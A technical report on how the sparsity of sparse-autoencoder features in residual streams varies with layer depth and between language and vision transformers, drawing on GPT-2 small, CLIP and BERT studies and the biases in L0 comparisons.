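# How the sparsity of residual-stream features varies with depth and between language models and vision transformers

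## The residual stream, its features and how sparsity is counted

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or small square patches of an image), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates that vector at every layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what these networks compute internally, call this vector the residual stream. Many of them think it is a sum of a few features drawn from a very long list, with features for things like a token being part of a surname, a passage being legal prose, or a patch containing fur. A basic property of any layer is how many features are active at once on a typical token.

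Researchers usually count features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. L0 is the average number of entries used per vector. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, L0 rises from about 12 near the input to about 70 in the later layers. In the image half of CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions, it runs to hundreds or thousands. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, compares the two but leaves the cause of the gap open. Both models have twelve layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so neither depth nor width can explain the gap. It comes from what the models represent in the stream or from how researchers counted.

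### A running sum

Each layer of a transformer, also called a block, has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each takes a linear projection of it as input and adds its own output back, so after block $\ell$ the vector for one token is

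$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial embedding and $a_j$ and $m_j$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of block $j$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, as a result, whatever a block adds stays in the stream until a later block subtracts it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information this way to free up space. Space is limited because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, the preceding neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. The number of active features may grow with depth as more blocks write to the stream, but deletion reduces it, and these ratios don't determine which effect is larger.

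The same additive structure means that the individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have no ready-made list of units to inspect and must find the meaningful directions some other way.

Layer numbering also differs between sources. The *0-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, shows that "layer 0" in the GPT-2 small set is the stream before the first block, which contains only the token and position embeddings. Joseph and colleagues record the stream after each block, so their layer 0 comes after one attention layer and one MLP.

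### Patches instead of words

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a plain transformer works well on images if it receives them as a sequence of patches. The model flattens each patch and maps it linearly to a vector, which it then processes as it would a word's vector. The survey *Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the number of patches as $N = HW/P^2$ for an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels and patches of side $P$. A 224-by-224 image yields 196 patches of side 16, or 49 of side 32, which is the patch size in the CLIP model that Joseph and colleagues studied. A patch's vector is called a spatial token at every layer.

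Many vision transformers add an extra token, the CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the image. It starts out the same for every image, and attention builds it into a summary of the whole image. In the original design, the classification depends only on the final CLS vector, so the spatial tokens' vectors after the last block do not affect it. In a language model, by contrast, training uses every token's final vector to predict the next token.

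GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, so a token cannot attend to later ones. A vision transformer does not predict the next patch, and each token can attend to all the others. GPT-2's tokens also come from a fixed vocabulary, and a given token always starts from the same embedding, whereas image patches have continuous values and hardly ever repeat.

The vision models also differ in their training objective. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for the text. A contrastive objective trains them to make the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. DINO, the other vision model that comes up often in this literature, learns from images alone through self-distillation,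 a form of self-supervised learning. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network on a different crop of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

### Superposition and the sparsity hypothesis

Counting features only makes sense if the residual stream decomposes into them. The standard argument that it does comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) and rests on three hypotheses.

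Linear representation is the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction $f_i$ in the vector space, and that the stream is a weighted sum of the directions present, $x \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$. Superposition is the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, $m > d$. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. Directions that aren't exactly perpendicular interfere with each other, so when one feature is active, those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. Sparsity limits this interference. If only $k$ of the $m$ features are active on a given token, with $k$ far below $d$, few features interfere at once and a threshold can filter out most of the interference.

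Their main demonstration uses a tiny network that must compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features are always on, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data are synthetic and sparse by construction, so the experiment shows what sparsity makes possible but not whether real features are sparse. To argue that they are, Elhage and colleagues give examples: most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

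The number of active features in GPT-2 and CLIP matters because active features interfere with one another. This interference can be estimated roughly by assuming that the $k$ active features are equally strong and point in random directions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so projecting the stream onto one feature's direction also picks up noise from the others, equal to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of that feature's strength. In 768 dimensions, the noise is about an eighth of the signal for 12 active features, 0.3 of it for 70 and 0.8 of it for 500, and it exceeds the signal for 1,000. These are not hard limits, because real features differ in strength and training can arrange directions better than chance does. But a description that uses more active features than the vector has coordinates is not sparse in the sense the superposition theory requires.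 If CLIP's counts are right, either its stream does not work as that theory describes, or the SAE has not found the features that make it work.

The number of nonzero neurons inside an MLP block, also called activation sparsity, is separate from feature sparsity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models whose neurons fired very sparsely and found that single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

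### Sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to search for these directions in the residual streams of language models. An SAE first encodes the stream vector $x$ into a long vector $z$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero, and then decodes it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

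The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, with one direction per feature, and the entries of $z$ give the strength of each feature on this token. The dictionary has many more entries than the stream has dimensions, with 24,576 in the GPT-2 small set and 49,152 in the CLIP set. In practice, a "feature" is one of these learned units, whether or not it matches a unit the model actually uses. The variants differ in the function $\sigma$ and the loss they minimise.

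| Variant | What $\sigma$ does | Training loss | What sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replaces negative values with zero | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ | The outcome of the penalty $\lambda$ |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest values | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ | Fixed in advance at $k$ |
| JumpReLU | Replaces values below a learned threshold $\theta$ with zero | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$ | The outcome of $\lambda$, or a chosen target |

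A ReLU SAE penalises the sum of its activations, $\lVert z\rVert_1$, instead of the number of nonzero ones, because a count provides no useful gradient for training. Since this penalty grows with the strength of each activation, it shrinks them all towards zero and makes the reconstruction worse than it need be. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a second problem that affects the count. When a feature is absent, the encoder's value for it is often slightly above zero, and a ReLU lets that through as a faint activation. A lower bias would remove these false positives, but it would also weaken the true activations. Part of a ReLU SAE's L0 may therefore come from barely active features.

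JumpReLU separates the two jobs by setting values below $\theta$ to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The penalty can then be the number of active features, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a way to estimate how the *expected* loss changes with the threshold, even though the loss on any single token changes only in jumps. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the simpler TopK method, which needs no penalty. Both methods reconstruct better than a plain ReLU SAE at the same L0, so L0 values from different variants are not directly comparable.

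All three have a deliberately simple encoder, which uses one matrix multiplication and one threshold to determine which features are present. Slower search methods could find sparser codes for the same vectors, but Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access. L0 therefore depends on both the layer and the SAE.

### The quantities in the tables

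L0 is the mean number of nonzero entries in $z$ over many tokens. It also equals the sum, over all dictionary entries, of the fraction of tokens on which each one fires. Very different dictionaries can therefore have the same L0. An L0 of 50 can come from 1,000 features that each fire on 5% of tokens or from 20,000 that each fire on 0.25%. A few features that fire often can add noticeably to L0. In SAEs with 131,072 entries, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% fired on more than a tenth of tokens. If there were 75 such features, they would contribute at least 7.5 to L0, which stayed below 100 in all their SAEs.

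A dead feature never fires, or fires so rarely that it makes no difference. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died without countermeasures, but only 7% died in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, when they used countermeasures. The remaining features are alive, and their share indicates how much of the dictionary a layer uses across the whole dataset, rather than for a single token.

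Reconstruction quality has two common measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}.$$

The other measure puts $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$, runs the remaining layers, and records how much worse the model's loss becomes. Many papers turn this into a percentage of loss recovered, on a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% is the loss after replacing the stream with zeros:

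$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Gao and colleagues object that the scale makes SAEs on the residual stream look better than they are, because setting the whole stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The percentages also can't be compared between language models and vision models, because the underlying loss is a different quantity.

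### The sparsity-fidelity curve

An SAE can nearly always reconstruct its input better by using more active features. To measure this trade-off, researchers train a series of SAEs on the same layer, vary $\lambda$ or $k$, and plot reconstruction quality against L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this at three depths of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. To compare interpretability, they then picked the SAEs at each depth with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. All three values describe the same layer equally well, so none of them is the single correct number of features active there.

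An invented example illustrates the consequences. In layer A, the strongest feature on each token accounts for 10% of the variance, and each subsequent feature accounts for 10% of what is left. If the features are perpendicular, keeping the $k$ strongest leaves an FVU of $0.9^k$. Layer B is the same but with 3% at each step, which gives an FVU of $0.97^k$. In layer C, the strongest feature accounts for half the variance, and each subsequent feature accounts for 3% of what is left. The table gives the explained variance.

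| Features kept | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 14% | 56% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 62% |
| 20 | 88% | 46% | 72% |
| 40 | 99% | 70% | 85% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 91% | 95% |

Suppose one team trains an SAE on layer A with a light sparsity penalty and reports an L0 of 40, while another trains one on layer B with a heavy penalty and reports 20. The first SAE explains 99% of the variance and the second 46%. Explaining 90% takes 22 features in layer A and 76 in layer B, so B is more than three times as dense as A, even though its reported L0 is half as large. Without the reconstruction quality, the two L0 figures reflect the penalties and can't show which layer is sparser.

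Layer C is ahead of layer A with 5 features but well behind with 20, and its early lead comes entirely from a single direction. When curves cross like this, which layer is sparser depends on the quality at which we compare them.

In one published set of CLIP SAEs from Joseph and colleagues, L0 on spatial tokens falls from 855 at layer 9 to 89 at layer 10, but the sparsity penalty could account for the whole drop. The penalty is more than a thousand times larger at layer 10, and explained variance falls from 99% to 72%. The same paper has a section headed "Vision SAE Sparsity is Higher than Language SAE Sparsity", where "higher" refers to L0, so the vision representations are the *less* sparse ones. It is safest to call a layer sparser only if it needs fewer features for the same quality.

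The dictionaries must also be the same size, because a larger one has more specialised entries, so fewer of them can reconstruct an activation equally well. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs gives an FVU of about 0.42 for 32 active features and 131,072 dictionary entries. Quadrupling the active features lowers the FVU to 0.34, and making the dictionary eight times larger instead lowers it to 0.36. An infinitely large dictionary could hold a separate entry for every possible vector and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but that L0 would reveal nothing about the model.

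TopK SAEs avoid the problem of uneven penalties, but they measure how large the error is when a layer may use only $k$ features, rather than how many features it uses. With $k$ set to 32 for both layers A and B, L0 is 32 by construction, and the layers differ in their FVUs, which are 3% and 38%. The same applies to JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0, such as those that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models with targets of 80 and 160.

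Their results also suggest that the choice of quality measure matters. Averaged over layers, doubling the target barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's loss. Two SAEs with the same explained variance can thus still differ in how well they preserve the model's performance. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, TopK is limited by giving every token exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated the token is. Any variation between tokens therefore also appears in the error rather than in the count.

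## Small BERT models: a sparsity measure tested on synthetic data

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to compare feature sparsity between a model's layers. Yun and colleagues had already applied sparse dictionary learning to all the residual-stream layers of a language model at once in 2021, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Both of these groups judged their features mainly by whether the texts that activated a feature had something in common. Deng and colleagues wanted a number that they could compare between layers and models.

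Deng and colleagues presented this work at a NeurIPS workshop. The deepest model in their layer comparison had eight layers, and most researchers have since moved to SAEs, so the work is now dated. It remains useful because they first tested their measures on synthetic data, where they knew how many features were active.

### Sparse coding without an encoder

The method takes $n$ activation vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$. It looks for a dictionary $\Phi$ and a set of non-negative coefficients $\alpha$ that minimise

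$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi;\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert X-\Phi\alpha\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1\right).$$

This has the same form as the training loss of a ReLU SAE. Every dictionary direction must have length 1, because otherwise the optimiser could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

Deng and colleagues search for the coefficients separately for each vector instead of computing them with an encoder. The search picks the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the vector and sets its coefficient to that product minus $\lambda/2$. It then subtracts the feature's contribution and repeats the process on what is left, until the next coefficient would be zero or negative. These searches alternate with gradient steps that improve the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues distrusted this sort of slower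 search.

### Four candidate measures

Deng and colleagues wanted a sparsity measure that stays the same when all activations are scaled by a common factor, varies continuously with the activations, and is close to $k$ for data in which each vector consists of $k$ fully active features. They compared four candidates. In the table, a bar means an average over vectors, $\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$ is the sum of one vector's coefficients, and $\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty$ is the largest of them.

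| Measure | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | $\overline{\lVert\alpha\rVert_0}$ | Ignores scale, but gives a barely active feature full weight |
| Final loss | $\mathcal{L}$ | Continuous, but changes with the scale of the activations |
| Average coefficient norm | $\overline{\lVert\alpha\rVert_1}\,/\,\overline{\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty}$ | Weights each feature by its strength relative to the strongest |
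| Normalized loss | $\mathcal{L}\,/\,(\lambda\,\overline{\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty})$ | Does the same, and adds a charge for reconstruction error |

The first of these is the same as L0. The third, the average coefficient norm, also depends on the relative strengths of the features. If a vector has four active features of strength 2, the coefficients add up to 8 and the largest is 2, so the norm is 8/2 = 4, the same as the count. If the strengths are instead 4, 2, 1 and 1, the norm falls to 8/4 = 2, while the count stays at 4. If the search also finds fifty spurious features of strength 0.01, the count rises to 54 but the norm rises only to about 2.1.

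With perfect reconstruction, the normalized loss equals the average coefficient norm. Suppose the vector with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a squared error of 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss is then $0.8 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4$, and dividing by $0.4 \times 4$ gives 2.5, compared with 2 under perfect reconstruction. The error term therefore raises the score of a sparse code that leaves out much of the vector. Deng and colleagues preferred the normalized loss in practice because it was more stable when they changed the settings.

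They believed that both of these measures were new, but the ratio in the average coefficient norm had already appeared in signal processing. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, places it at one end of a family of measures,

$$s_q(x) = \left(\frac{\lVert x\rVert_q}{\lVert x\rVert_1}\right)^{q/(1-q)},$$

in which $q$ controls how much small entries matter. At $q=0$ the formula gives the plain count. At $q=\infty$ it gives the sum divided by the maximum, and an entry hardly registers unless it is close to the largest one. For strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the result is 4 at $q=0$, 3.4 at $q=1$, 2.9 at $q=2$ and 2 at $q=\infty$. All of them agree when the strengths are equal. Two layers with the same number of active features can therefore get different scores from Deng and colleagues' measures if the features in one layer are more uneven in strength.

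### Data with a known answer

The synthetic tests used 1,024 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each feature was active with a fixed probability, chosen so that $a$ features were active on average, and each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 1. Each of the 16,384 generated vectors included a little noise, and the sparse coding used a dictionary of 2,048 entries.

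Because the average strength is one half, they took $a/2$ rather than $a$ as the correct answer. The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss both stayed close to $a/2$ until it reached about 20, or about 40 active features, and then levelled off. This is probably because a sum of many random vectors looks increasingly like Gaussian noise, so adding more features changes little.

The count of non-zero entries was too high, partly because of the choice of target. Even a perfect recovery would give a count of $a$, twice the "correct" value, and faint spurious coefficients can only raise it. The test is therefore good evidence that the two new measures behave as intended, but weaker evidence against counting, since $a$ is the right answer for someone who wants to know how many features are present, however faint.

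A second test used three kinds of data that are not sparse combinations of features: Gaussian noise, noise with a few very large vectors, and vectors whose coordinates are random signs. Both new measures clearly separated all three from sparse data. The count failed on the noise with very large vectors. The final loss could not reliably separate sparse data from Gaussian noise, even after Deng and colleagues rescaled every dataset to the same average length.

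They repeated the tests under other conditions. Halving or doubling the noise left the ceiling at about 20. Doubling the dictionary size lowered it to about 16, and doubling the number of true features raised it to about 32. In a space of only 64 dimensions, the measures did not reliably distinguish 20 active features from no sparsity. The ceiling depends partly on the number of true features, which nobody knows for a real model. Unless the ceiling rises steeply with width, these measures could not have distinguished 70 active features, as in GPT-2 small's later layers, from the hundreds in CLIP's image encoder.

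Real activations are probably harder to decompose than this artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes earlier synthetic tests for typically using about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs in practice have 32 to 256 times as many entries as dimensions. Deng and colleagues used four and eight times as many features as dimensions, and their features fire independently of one another, unlike features such as "dog" and "animal". A more recent benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, arranges about two thirds of them in hierarchies, and has a true L0 of 34.

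### Sparse embeddings and a dense middle

Deng and colleagues first applied the normalized loss to token embeddings. They used four small versions of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, along with GPT-2, the similar GPT-Neo, and three models trained on simple children's stories. Every set of embeddings scored far below a Gaussian control. The scores also fell in the range where the measure had worked on synthetic data, and the decompositions explained over 90% of the variance.

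The control is important because sparse coding returns a number for any data, including noise. The control does not show that the directions mean anything, and Deng and colleagues offered only a few examples as evidence that they do. In one of them, the GPT-2 embedding of "season" split into three features, for television and radio episodes, seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

Wider embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the width. Deng and colleagues think a wider space lets a model separate more meanings. The wider models are also larger in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

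The comparison between layers used the four BERT models, run on sentences from a set of 800,000 taken from Wikipedia abstracts. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. The layers then became denser with depth, and the last ones became sparser again. The average coefficient norm showed a similar pattern. BERT Tiny has only two layers, and Mini and Small have four each, so only Medium, with eight, has enough layers to show the pattern in much detail.

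Deng and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each model so that the decomposition explained at least 98% of the variance at every layer. This kept reconstruction quality roughly constant, which many later comparisons did not do. But 98% is a minimum, and small differences above it can matter. In the invented layer A of the previous section, where each feature explains 10% of the remaining variance, reaching 98% takes 38 features and reaching 99.5% takes 51.

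The choice of $\lambda$ may also bias comparisons between layers. Deng and colleagues found that $\lambda$ worked best at about a tenth of the largest coefficient, and they adjusted it to the data when they had enough computing power. For the BERT layers they didn't, so they used a single value for all the layers of a model. The normalized loss is independent of scale only if $\lambda$ grows along with the activations. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty on weak features is relatively smaller in a layer with larger activations, so the search keeps more of them and the layer looks denser. BERT rescales each vector after every addition to the stream, so this bias may be small.

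The levelling off above 20 is a smaller problem for the result. If the middle layers came near the ceiling, the measure would understate how dense they are, but it would not create a false rise. The order of the layers by density is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences between them. It is less clear whether the rise comes from more active features, because the score also goes up when the same number of features become more equal in strength.

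Deng and colleagues suggest that the model detects more and more higher-level features as it goes deeper, then keeps only those most important for predicting the next token. But BERT fills in hidden words using the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. The explanation could be adapted to that task, but it would still be a guess, since they did not examine which features disappear in the last layers.

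### Other measures since

No later paper appears to have reused either of the two new measures or tested them on other models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) does raise the same problem that prompted them, that a simple count includes many tiny activations. It instead counts how many of a token's features, taken from strongest to weakest, are needed to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, that gives two features at 75% and four at 95%.

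Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used the $q=1$ measure from Lopes's family, but for a different purpose. They add up each SAE feature's activation over a whole dataset, convert the totals into shares $p_i$, and compute

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

$F$ measures how many features a layer uses overall, giving less weight to rare and weak ones, rather than how many are active on one token. In toy networks that represent 20 features with five neurons, $F$ correlated at 0.94 with reference values that Bereska and colleagues calculated from the networks' weights. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, $F$ rose in the early layers, fell through the middle, rose again and then fell at the end. This pattern differs from BERT's, but it does not contradict Deng and colleagues' findings because they measured a different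 quantity.

A more serious problem is that reconstruction may not reveal the true number of features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs on synthetic data built from 50 features, some of which tend to occur together, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 blended features that occur together, yet it reconstructed the data *better* than a dictionary of the true features held to the same L0, with an error of 2.73 against 4.88. An SAE can therefore do well on the sparsity-fidelity curve without having found the right features. The curve still measures how compactly a dictionary can describe a layer, which is enough for comparing layers, but it doesn't give a count of the model's own features.

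Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead look for the right L0 in the dictionary. They train SAEs at many values of L0 and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions, which is higher when features are blended. On the synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. In a separate test, SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at detecting known concepts from a few features. On this evidence, they think that most published SAEs, which often have an L0 below 100, use too few features. In one Gemma layer, however, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the exact number.

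## GPT-2 small: twelve layers measured with one penalty

Deng and colleagues kept reconstruction quality roughly constant across BERT's layers and compared how sparse the layers were. The GPT-2 figures at the start of this report instead come from SAEs trained with the same penalty at every layer, so L0 and reconstruction quality both vary between layers. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), an informal post, released twelve ReLU SAEs, one per layer. Each has 24,576 features and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 coefficient of 0.00008.

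### Bloom's table

Bloom also reports the sum of a token's activations, and the last column below divides that sum by L0. The loss is the model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the residual stream. It is 3.3 without an SAE.

| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Alive features | Loss with SAE | Mean strength of an active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 | 0.4 |
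| 1 | 14.7 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 3.33 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.07% | 80.0% | 3.37 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 96.97% | 86.3% | 3.48 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.77% | 97.7% | 3.44 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.90% | 99.7% | 3.45 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.90% | 100% | 3.44 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 93.08% | 100% | 3.45 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 92.57% | 100% | 3.45 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.05% | 100% | 3.45 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.12% | 100% | 3.52 | 4.0 |
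| 11 | 59.2 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 | 4.6 |

The summary at the top of Bloom's post gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but the table has 12.24. The 5 may have been taken by mistake from the neighbouring column, where layer 0 has a summed activation of 4.58. The summary also has L0 dropping in the last two layers, but in the table it drops at layer 10 and then partly recovers.

Bloom records the stream as it enters each block, so layer 9 is the stream after nine blocks, or layer 8 in Joseph and colleagues' numbering. The table has no row for the stream after the last block.

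Layer 0 is a special case because a vector there is just a token embedding plus a position embedding. Two dictionary entries would be enough to represent it if the dictionary had one for every token and every position. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, twice the number of dictionary entries, so the SAE has to represent many tokens with combinations of shared entries.

In the comments on Bloom's post, another researcher tried to reproduce the results for layers 1 and 7. On the same kind of text, the L0 values were close to Bloom's, at 15 and 59, but the losses were far worse, at 6.45 and 4.38. The losses differed because Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while the other researcher had used passages of any length. GPT-2 learns a separate embedding for each position, and the SAEs had not been trained on the later ones. With 128-token passages, the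 researcher reproduced Bloom's results. The table therefore describes short passages. Bloom had also noticed that the number of active features sometimes grows over the course of a prompt, so longer passages might give somewhat higher counts.

The same researcher found that Bloom's formula for explained variance did not subtract the mean, which makes the result too high. Bloom corrected this, recalculated the two layers and got very similar figures.

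### More features, or the same features more often

Between layer 0 and layer 9 of Bloom's SAEs, L0 rises mostly because each alive feature fires more often, and only partly because more features are alive. At layer 0, about 19,700 features are alive and the average one fires on one token in 1,600. At layer 9, all 24,576 are alive and the average one fires on one token in 350. The number of alive features grows by a quarter, while the average firing rate more than quadruples.

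An average could hide a few features that fire on almost everything. To find them, Bloom plots feature density histograms, which show how many features fire at each rate on a logarithmic scale. Dead features pile up at the far left. Dense features, which Bloom defines as those that fire on more than about one token in a hundred, are at the right. They help reconstruction a great deal but generally have no clear meaning, although a few are reasonable, such as one for tokens that begin with a space. In a good SAE, most features fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000.

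Bloom's accompanying training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, notes that dense features disappear after layer 5, while the right-hand peak of the histogram grows with every layer. The rise in L0 from layer 6 to layer 9 must therefore come from many moderately common features. The report suggests that the later layers may contain more true features and need larger dictionaries.

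The shares of alive features fit that suggestion, since the early layers leave up to a fifth of the dictionary unused and the later layers use all of it. Part of the increase in L0 with depth could therefore come from a shortage of dictionary entries. Training larger SAEs on the later layers would test this.

The share of features that are alive also depends on the training method. Bloom used "ghost gradients", an extra loss term meant to revive dead features, and at first thought they explained why so few features were dead. The code turned out to have a bug, and after further tests Bloom concluded instead that the later layers' SAEs had few dead features because the dictionaries were smaller than in earlier attempts.

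### Longer vectors and a weaker penalty

The length, or norm, of residual-stream vectors tends to increase with depth. In GPT-2 small, it grows faster than exponentially. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version, it grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post that proposes a modified SAE, reports similar differences between layers in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. The norm falls in parts of some other models.

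One explanation is that each block rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so a feature's influence depends on its share of the whole vector. It is easier to shrink an old feature's share by writing new features at a larger size than to subtract the old one exactly. A few outlier dimensions, which Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* tracks through GPT-2 small's stream, also add to the norms.

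Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that this growth could distort the comparison between layers. If every activation doubles, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles. Using a single L1 coefficient for all layers would then make the later ones look denser. The same bias may have affected Deng and colleagues' BERT comparison.

The effect is easy to derive for one feature. Suppose the stream contains a feature of strength $a$ along a direction of length 1, and the SAE gives it an activation $c \geq 0$. Its contribution to the loss is

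$$(a-c)^2 + \lambda c.$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $-2(a-c)+\lambda$, which is zero at $c = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, that value would be negative, and the best the SAE can do is to leave the feature out. The optimum is therefore

$$c^* = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature's strength and removes any feature weaker than that amount. If the features are perpendicular to one another, the penalty acts on each one separately.

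If a vector contains three perpendicular features of strength 50, 5 and 1, and $\lambda = 4$, the SAE subtracts 2 from each strength and sets negative results to zero. The activations are 48, 3 and 0, so L0 is two. If the vector is four times as long, the strengths are 200, 20 and 4, the activations are 198, 18 and 2, and L0 is three. The features and their relative strengths are the same in both cases, and a block that rescales its input would receive the same vector. In general, making the vectors $s$ times as long has the same effect on L0 as dividing $\lambda$ by $s$.

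*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* uses the same derivation to explain why ReLU SAEs produce reconstructions that are too small. The post also reports results for a second model measured with one penalty, the six-layer Pythia-70M. L0 rose from 13 after the first block to 81 after the last, with a small dip at layer 4. The loss for these SAEs used plain squared error, so Lang's objection applies to them in full. The post gives their raw squared error but not their explained variance, so it is hard to tell how much of the sixfold rise in L0 comes from longer vectors.

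### Did Bloom's code have this problem?

Bloom accepted Lang's point, but later comments on the post cast doubt on whether it applies to these SAEs. One commenter said that Bloom's code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations. Another quoted a line of the code that divides the squared error by the norm of the centred vector (the square root of its summed squares), and asked what the square root was for. Nobody in the thread answered. The choice of divisor has a large effect, as the table shows for vectors $s$ times as long.

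| Error term in the loss | Error grows by | Penalty grows by | Pressure for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $s^2$ | $s$ | Weaker |
| Squared error divided by the norm | $s$ | $s$ | Unchanged |
| Squared error divided by the variance | 1 | $s$ | Stronger |

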